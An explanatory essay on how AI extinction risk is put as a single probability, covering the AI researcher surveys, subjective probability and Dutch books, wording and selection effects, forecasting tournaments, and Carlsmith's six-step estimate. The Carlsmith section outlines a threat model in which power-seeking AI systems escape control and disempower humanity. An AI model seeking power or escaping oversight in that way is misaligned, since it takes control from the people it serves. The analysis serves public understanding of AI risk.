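# AI extinction risk as a single probability: whether precise numbers make the claim more credible

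## What a 16 percent chance of extinction means

In October 2023, 1,321 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers averaged 16.2 percent. The question was part of the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, with 2,778 participants who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presented the results in October 2025. Disempowerment here means that people survive but permanently lose control over their future, so "a 16 percent chance of extinction" leaves out part of what the researchers estimated.

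The 16.2 percent average is a mean. The median was only 5 percent, so at least half of the researchers answered 5 percent or less, and a minority with high answers pulled the mean up. Kauk (2026) went back to the survey data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Forecasters sometimes write such figures as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 16.2 percent is odds of about 0.19, or roughly one to five, and 5 percent is one to nineteen.

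The survey used expert elicitation, which means asking experts for numerical judgements where data are missing, so its numbers are not measurements of AI systems. A person who answers 16 percent expects, on balance, that there will be no catastrophe, so the mean is not the share of researchers who expect one. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the predictions as "a reliable guide to objective truth", because the respondents are experts in AI research and may have no general skill at forecasting. They still count AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

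Well-known individuals also give numbers, which people in the field call their P(doom). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Both figures appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race towards such systems. Neither man was answering the survey's question, and neither statement mentions extinction.

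### Degrees of belief and bets

These figures are subjective probabilities, or credences. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. Two researchers who know different things can hold different credences about the same event without either having made a mistake.

Philosophers have long used betting to put a number on confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic definition, by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Your credence in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If that price is 16 cents for a ticket on rain tomorrow, your credence in rain is 16 percent. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who worked out a similar theory in 1926, observed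 that every decision is in a sense a bet. Leaving your umbrella at home, for example, is a bet on dry weather.

Bets on extinction do not work like this. During the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end, which is a prize he could not have spent. A sensible person should pay nothing for a ticket on extinction, whether she thinks extinction almost impossible or almost certain, and so her price reveals nothing about her belief. A bet on an event that nobody can verify is no better as a way of drawing out a credence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* the betting interpretation is then incomplete. The usual repair is to ask which price a person regards as fair to both sides, whether or not anyone trades. On that reading, a researcher who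 answers 16 percent is about as confident of an AI catastrophe as of drawing a white ball from an urn with 16 white balls and 84 black ones. (The definition also assumes that each person has exactly one fair price. Some may have only a range.)

### What coherence requires

A person's credences must be coherent. This means that none is below 0, a logical truth gets 1, and if two events can't both happen, the credence that one or the other happens equals the sum of the two separate credences.

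The best-known argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of a person who has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and also 0.51 in its denial. She considers a one-dollar ticket on each to be worth 51 cents, so she pays $1.02 for the pair. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses two cents either way.

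Suppose a researcher answers the survey question by giving 16 percent to extinction or disempowerment, then gives 20 percent to extinction alone. Extinction is one way the broader event can happen, so it cannot be more probable. A bookmaker can use these answers to make the researcher lose money whatever happens. The bookmaker sells him a ticket on extinction for 20 cents and buys from him a ticket on the broader event for 16 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if its event occurs. The researcher is now down four cents. If extinction occurs, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If only disempowerment occurs, he owes the bookmaker a dollar. If neither occurs, he is still down four cents.

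Conversely, in 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that, within suitable limits on the bets allowed, nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent credences. The encyclopedia's full-length entry on the subject, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, covers this theorem and the doubts about what it establishes. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of each bet would give her a sure gain. Ramsey and de Finetti regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, which is a better reason to avoid it than the risk of losing money to a bookmaker.

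Coherence is a weak requirement, though. A researcher who gives AI catastrophe 16 percent and its absence 84 percent is coherent, and so is one who says 0.01 and 99.99 percent, or 99 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who coherently assigns a probability of 0.999 to the proposition that the sentence he is reading rules the universe. A theory that requires only coherence lacks an "analogue of truth", something in the world that makes one coherent set of credences better than another.

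Ramsey proposed that if a person always believes to the same degree that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. This match is now called calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 percent chance, about 20 percent of them happen.

Deference to experts is another way to connect a credence with the world. If a weather forecaster you trust puts the chance of rain at 10 percent, you may well adopt 10 percent as your own credence. A newspaper reader who adopts the researchers' 16 percent is doing the same. But the forecaster has earned that trust through many forecasts that could be checked against the next day's weather, and the survey respondents have no comparable record on catastrophes.

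### Whether a one-off event has a probability

Many people first learn about probability as frequency. A fair die shows a six in about one throw out of six. If 5,000 of an insurer's 100,000 drivers make a claim in a year, the insurer can estimate the chance of a claim at about 5 percent, set premiums accordingly, and check the estimate against the next year's claims. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), begins with an example from 1662. The London merchant John Graunt used parish death records, from which anyone could repeat his calculation, to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday.

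On the frequency view, a probability is the proportion of cases with a given outcome in a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. If someone tosses a coin only once, the probability of heads is then either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it leads to an objection to the 16 percent figure. Humanity will develop advanced AI only once, so according to the objection there is no series of trials in which to count catastrophes, and therefore no probability to estimate.

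A broader reference class does not obviously help. In an essay, the Cosmos Institute notes that AI extinction might count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and the institute finds no principled way to choose among them. Ordinary cases have a milder form of this problem. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, though for men and non-smokers it can at least be estimated from recorded deaths.

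The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that people judge one-off events all the time and act on their judgements. In his main example, experts study the available rockets and tell a space agency that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. Their judgement is useful even though they have no earlier Mars programmes to count. But "unlikely" is imprecise. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then are both very unlikely, though not equally so, and an agency might sensibly do one thing at 5 percent and another at 25. Alexander sees a percentage as a more precise way to express a judgement that people already express in words.

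He also denies that giving a precise number means claiming precise knowledge. The probability of heads is 50 percent for a coin you know to be fair, and also for a coin you suspect of bias if you have no idea which side the bias favours. The probability alone doesn't show how much information it is based on, so readers have to find that out separately.

The argument relies more on track records. Suppose Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, puts the chance that a president will be impeached at 17 percent. Events that the team gives a 17 percent chance happen about 17 percent of the time, the estimate changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader would do better in the long run by relying on it than by picking a number at random. If a critic insists that this still isn't a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it exactly as before.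 His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20 percent.

The Cosmos Institute accepts forecasters' record but argues that success on ordinary forecasting questions is no evidence of accuracy about an event without precedent. A forecaster's 17 percent on a ceasefire is useful because the same forecaster has given that probability to hundreds of other events, on questions with short horizons and a history of similar events. The essay argues that calling the extinction number a rough heuristic does not solve the problem, because people should then stop using it to calculate expected value (probability multiplied by what is at stake). If it is a serious input to policy, they should hold it to the corresponding standard. The essay likens the field to a room of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1 to 99 percent.

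Alexander anticipates part of this. He agrees that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars or impeachment, but he still thinks a number is the best way to state a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing should say 50 percent. Most people find that absurd because they do know things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. His case does not depend on the 50 percent figure, which is doubtful because someone with no information could just as well divide the future into extinction, disempowerment and neither, and give the first two a combined probability of two thirds.

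In its strict form the objection is too broad, because it would also rule out giving a probability for the next election. Even the Cosmos Institute regards subjective probability as useful where good data are missing. A researcher who answers 16 percent is reporting a credence, and it is reasonable to have a credence in something that can happen only once. The objection is stronger against drawing a conclusion about the world from that credence. A forecaster's past accuracy supports such a conclusion for elections, but for AI extinction the support has to come mostly from the researchers' reasons, which a bare percentage leaves out. Alexander seems to agree, since he advises anyone puzzled by Bengio's 20 percent to read Bengio.

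### Two senses of "credible"

Saying that a number makes a claim more credible can mean either that people who see the number believe the claim more, or that the number gives them better reason to believe it. Psychology experiments can show whether people believe the claim more, but whether they have better reason to depends on the evidence behind the number. A figure like 16.2 percent might persuade people because its decimal place makes it look like a measurement, whatever its origin, while a well-supported estimate might persuade nobody.

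Claims about extinction can also persuade people without a number. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement gave no probability, but the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in his sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says it became a "rallying cry".

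*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured belief in the first, psychological sense. Soares gave a talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, followed by a moderated conversation with Kestin. Before and after the event, audience members, who had chosen to attend, answered a version of the survey question that assumed AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent band to the 60 to 80 percent band. Their average confidence in their answers rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The survey cannot show whether they had good reason to become more worried and more confident, because that depends on the arguments they heard.

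Agreement among many sources can also mislead. In November 2026 Kauk put the survey's question to 241 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the answers likely echo the training data, including published polls of experts. If so, the models' agreement adds no independent evidence for the human estimates, though it may well make them more persuasive.

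## How question wording and choice of respondents change the answer

The mean of 16.2 percent comes from one of four questions about catastrophe that Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them and offered $50 or an equivalent reward for taking part.

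The team gave most questions to only a random subset of the sample, both to keep the questionnaire short and to see how much wording affects answers. If two random groups of this size give clearly different answers to similar questions, the cause is probably the wording rather than differences between the respondents.

Every participant received one question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume such machines will exist and divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant then received one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. The general question, which produced the 16.2 percent figure, was about the probability that future AI advances cause either outcome. In the control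 question, the cause was instead "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question added a time limit to the general one.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control: inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
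| 100-year: AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

(In one passage Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column as people who gave more than 10 percent, and elsewhere as people who gave at least 10 percent. Only "at least" fits the control question. If 51 percent had answered more than 10, the median would have been above 10.)

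### A special case with a higher probability

Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer was 10 percent for the question about loss of control and 5 percent for the general question. No researcher saw both questions, so the inconsistency is between the groups' answers, not within any one person's. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error. The 2022 survey, with much smaller groups, had the same two medians.

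Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can seem more probable than a bare event because the detail helps people imagine how the event would come about. Here, "human inability to control" AI describes a mechanism that "future AI advances" leaves out. But some researchers may instead have taken the inability as given and estimated how likely it would then be to end in catastrophe. That conditional probability can be higher than the answer to the general question without any inconsistency.

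In October 2025 Grace, who has led every round of the survey, answered its critics in a methodology *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey. She argues that the question variants support each other. If half of one group gives at least a 5 percent chance to catastrophe within 100 years, or to catastrophe by a particular route, then that half must give at least 5 percent to catastrophe by any route at any time. The reasoning is valid, and it makes a median of at least 5 percent look fairly secure. But by the same reasoning, the answers from the group asked about losing control of AI imply a median of at least 10 percent for the general question, and the people who were asked that question gave a median of 5 percent.

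Limiting the question to the next 100 years made little difference. The mean answer was 1.8 points lower than for the general question, a gap that could be chance. Researchers may believe that nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or many of them may have given the limit little thought, and the answers fit both explanations.

### Why the mean falls to 9 percent

The "extremely bad" question had the same median as the general question but a much lower mean, so the difference comes from the high answers. At least a quarter of those who answered the general question gave a probability of 19 percent or more. Only about one in ten put the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes at 25 percent or more.

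The requirement that the five answers add up to 100 probably explains much of this. A researcher asked only about extinction can write 50 percent without considering what else might happen. If she has to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, giving 50 to the worst leaves 50 for the other four, and she may notice that she also gives "on balance good" a substantial chance. Someone with no opinion might answer 50 percent to the single question but put 20 percent on each of the five outcomes.

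The two questions also describe different events, which makes their answers harder to compare. "Extremely bad" could include catastrophes that leave humanity alive and in charge, and the question assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives. Both should raise the answer. But the question does not mention disempowerment, and a researcher might count a mild version of that as "on balance bad" instead, which would lower the answer. Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability in any of these answers is for literal extinction. She adds that some respondents wrote in other risks, which is some evidence that the share is low.

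The trend also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the mean for the general question rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. Someone could cite only the fall to argue that researchers were becoming calmer. The half-point rise could easily be due to chance, since only 149 people answered the general question in 2022.

### Human-level AI in 17 years or in 34

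Grace and colleagues found larger effects of wording when they asked about dates. They asked half the participants how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. They gave the other half three periods and asked how likely it was to be feasible by the end of each. The first format produced a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. The published forecast of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two. The second format had also produced later forecasts than the first in 2016 and 2022.

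Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the answer even more. Some participants estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this "full automation of labor" by 2116. The forecast for every task reached 50 percent by 2047, about 70 years earlier. Yet occupations are more or less made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three rounds of the survey up to 2023. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They point out that only participants asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time.

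Format does not always matter this much. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public forecast when an AI system will have subjective experience, again with either the dates or the probabilities fixed in advance, and the two formats produced no significant difference. Grace and colleagues did not run a similar test on the extinction question, and this result makes it hard to guess what one would have shown. They do include framing effects among their reasons for warning about the predictions.

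### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found the most extreme wording effect. It asked college graduates for the probability that humanity will go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and their median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up, the institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

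One explanation is that people asked for a percentage think of the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but not impossible then writes 1 or 5, because those are small numbers on that scale. A 1 in 20 chance no longer looks small next to a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning. But the examples may also have led people to give answers that were too low. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects. An answer of 1 in 15 million makes human extinction 50 times less likely than one person's death by lightning, and nothing in the experiment shows that this is nearer the truth than 5 percent.

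People disagree about whether AI researchers would react in the same way. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who believed 0.0001 percent would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers answered 10 or 50 percent, and it would be odd if all of them also believed the probability was tiny. Respondents who had already thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably seen other examples of rare events, gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than the rest. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member wrote in the comments under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that the size of the effect had surprised them and that it probably applied less to experts.

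These are good reasons to doubt a 750,000-fold drop among researchers, but they do not rule out a smaller one. The lowest answers have little effect on the mean. If every researcher who wrote 1 percent had written one in a million instead, the mean of 16.2 percent would have fallen by less than one percentage point. It would fall substantially only if the odds format lowered the answers of those who said 20, 50 or 70 percent.

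Fixed answer options can distort answers in a similar way. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online survey of the public, describes an earlier poll in which the lowest available answer was 1 in 100, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labeled "Slight possibility". A respondent who put the risk at one in a million could only overstate it. The online survey let people type a percentage instead. It also asked how confident they were in that figure, on the hypothesis that answers vary so much because many people have no firm opinion.

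An answer of 50 percent is especially hard to interpret, because people also commonly say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I have no idea". If one in ten of the researchers had answered 50 percent for that reason, their answers would account for 5 of the 16.2 points in the mean but would hardly affect the median. Grace and colleagues' extinction questions give no way to identify such people. At the Harvard event, the median answer before the talk fell in the band from 40 to 60 percent, which Kestin and Soares had labelled "roughly a coin flip", and only 17 percent of the audience were very or completely confident in their answers. Some of the people who chose that band may well have meant that they had no idea, though the survey can't show how many.

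### The 15 percent who replied

About 15 percent of the researchers who received an invitation took part in the 2023 survey, which is not unusual. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent and suggested that the rate would be about 10 percent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Still, if worried researchers were more willing to reply, the results overstate how worried the field is.

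Grace and colleagues tried to prevent self-selection. Their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and they offered payment to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. They also compared public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66 percent as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average. None of these differences seems likely to have changed the result much. Seniority made little difference to opinions, and the median for the extinction questions was 5 percent in both industry and academia. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to reply, but their median was 10 percent, so their lower response rate would, if anything,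 have reduced the overall figure.

Selection by opinion is harder to check than selection by job title. Grace's best argument in the FAQ is that the median stays at 5 percent among people who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of alarm. Only 10.3 percent of participants reported a great deal of thought. Of those who started answering, 95 percent reached the end, which is evidence against sceptics having quit when they reached the topic of extinction. Even if the least concerned 5 percent had dropped out and another 5 percent had skipped the question, the median would still have been 5 percent.

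All of this protects the median, but the headline number is a mean, which depends much more on the highest answers. If one participant in ten came from the AI safety community and those people averaged 34 percent, the mean for everyone else would be about 14 percent instead of 16.2. That correction is modest, but nobody knows the real proportion. It is also hard to learn anything about the 85 percent who did not respond. In the 2024 round, Grace added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Out of tens of thousands, twelve did so, and two of them mentioned the consequences they expected such research to have.

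Results also vary between surveys of AI researchers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two of the same conferences and found a median of 2 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes, compared with 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when they expected human-level AI. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040 among participants in conferences on general AI, 2048 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among members of the Greek AI society. This ten-year spread is smaller than the 17-year difference that Grace and colleagues later produced within a single group by changing the question format.

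### Superforecasters and experts

For extinction risk, though, the choice of group makes a large difference. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts worked alongside superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Participants gave probabilities for a range of threats, explained and debated their reasons, and then revised their answers. The results for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were as follows.

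| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Experts on nuclear war and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The intervals show how far each median might have moved if the institute had recruited other people of the same kind, not how uncertain anyone is about extinction. The tournament had 88 superforecasters but fewer than 60 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risks combined, so the interval for AI experts is wide and slightly overlaps that of the superforecasters. Members of each group disagreed much more than the medians suggest. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

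The AI experts' 3 percent is close to the 5 percent in the survey of researchers, particularly since the tournament question covered only extinction. The superforecasters are the outliers. Their record on short-run questions does not settle whom to believe, because the institute later found no correlation between participants' accuracy on such questions and their beliefs about existential risk (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*).

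The institute gave participants incentives to share their best arguments over four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Discussion should have brought the two sides closer if they had simply known different things, so the gap probably has less to do with missing facts than with how people judge the same facts, for example whether they begin from the long record of technologies that did not destroy humanity or from arguments about what a superhuman AI would do.

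The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1 percent and the concerned participants put it at 25 percent, which is 250 times as high. In the tournament, the AI experts' median was only about eight times that of the superforecasters. The institute chose the collaboration's participants for their disagreement, so the larger gap does not mean that the dispute had grown. The two estimates show how far apart informed people can be, but they do not represent the typical views of superforecasters and AI experts.

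### People who came because of the subject

Estimates are higher among people who work on the danger or have sought out information about it. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a mean of 34 percent and a median of 25 percent, with a range from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One respondent put the probability of extinction itself below 10 percent and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment.

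Few people would devote a career to AI safety if they thought the risk was one in a million, so this group was bound to give high estimates. Those estimates could still be right, because the attendees have probably studied the arguments more closely than anyone else and may have become worried because the danger is real. But the same numbers would appear if the work merely attracted people who were already worried, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, found that answers also varied by employer.

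The Harvard audience gave an even higher mean before the event, 50.5 percent, which was three times the AI researchers' mean on a question with almost the same wording. Kestin and Soares suggest several reasons for the difference besides the assumption of largely unimpeded development. The audience had come for a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they had to pick from seven bands instead of writing a number. Two and a half years of AI progress had also passed since the researchers answered. The bands matter most at the bottom, because every answer under 5 percent is counted as 2.5 percent in the mean, even if the person thinks the risk is negligible.

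After about an hour of talk and discussion, the mean estimate was 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. An estimate that can shift by several points after an hour's conversation is not very resilient, meaning that new evidence or arguments would easily move it.

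The general public's estimates also vary between surveys. In the tournament's survey of the public, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that when it asked Americans about the same outcome, the most common answer was about 1 percent but the median was about 15 percent. A 2023 YouGov poll offered answers in words instead of numbers and set no deadline, and 44 percent of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race.

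| Group | Year | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the talk | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI if development is largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

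The AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament are the only groups in this table that gave very different answers to the same question. The other large differences are between groups that were asked different questions, so part of the gap between 0.38 and 50 percent comes from the event and the answer format. Definitions cannot explain all of it, because the two tournament groups disagreed about an identical event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that across the field, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often differ widely on both timelines and risk.

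### Newer surveys

The researchers' 16.2 percent figure is three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey, and Kauk used it as the human benchmark for language models in November.

The more recent studies of experts measure other things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk would be over the next five years. Of the people whose invitations the organisers could track, 20 percent completed the survey. The results cannot be compared with the 16.2 percent because the experts rated severity, and over only five years.

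Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of the people who volunteered to forecast that year's progress gave more than a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. Among the researchers in 2023, 38 percent had given 10 percent or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes its forecasters as similar to junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. The whole difference could therefore come from the change in respondents rather than from growing alarm.

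*Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented the Forecasting Research Institute's new panel of experts. For one early result, the institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually pick each one as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The institute reported this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, although the question had not asked for a probability. A forecaster who expected 23 percent of the panel to choose that scenario would give the same answer whether almost certain of that share or only mildly confident in it. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

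## Estimates built by multiplying steps

The people in these surveys each gave one number for the whole catastrophe. Another way to reach a number is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. A probability that rests on such an assumption is a conditional probability. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is:

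P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a storm has a 50 percent chance of forming, a storm that forms has a 40 percent chance of reaching the coast, and a storm that reaches the coast has a 10 percent chance of breaching the sea wall. Multiplying these chances gives a 2 percent chance of a flood by this route. The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, so people dispute only which steps to use and what numbers to give them.

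### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems outside human control will permanently disempower nearly everyone, and that this will destroy humanity's long-term potential. His argument is about systems that make plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. These appear in the table as "advanced systems".

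| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
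| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two steps at 40 percent lower the result most. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will actually encounter, and he is much less sure that this is hard. On the fifth step, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control, and that the world might react in time.

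He calls the 5 percent "highly-unstable" and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. The update gives no new values for the steps, but large changes weren't needed. Raising the third step to 60 percent and the fifth to 55 percent gives 10.6 percent.

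A slight lean towards optimism or pessimism has a large effect on the result because it enters the calculation six times. Someone who gives each of six steps 60 percent gets 4.7 percent, while 70 percent per step gives 11.8 percent and 80 percent gives 26 percent. Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim about the 2050s is closer to 60 or 80 percent, yet the choice changes the answer more than fivefold. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that multiplying many values with independent errors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which values range over many orders of magnitude. So people who differ only moderately on each step can reach very different estimates of extinction risk.

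### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviews are public, and their overall estimates range from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, so the highest is almost four million times the lowest. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. The table compares Carlsmith with the superforecasters and five of the reviewers: the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and an anonymous software engineer.

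| | Possible | Incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
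| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

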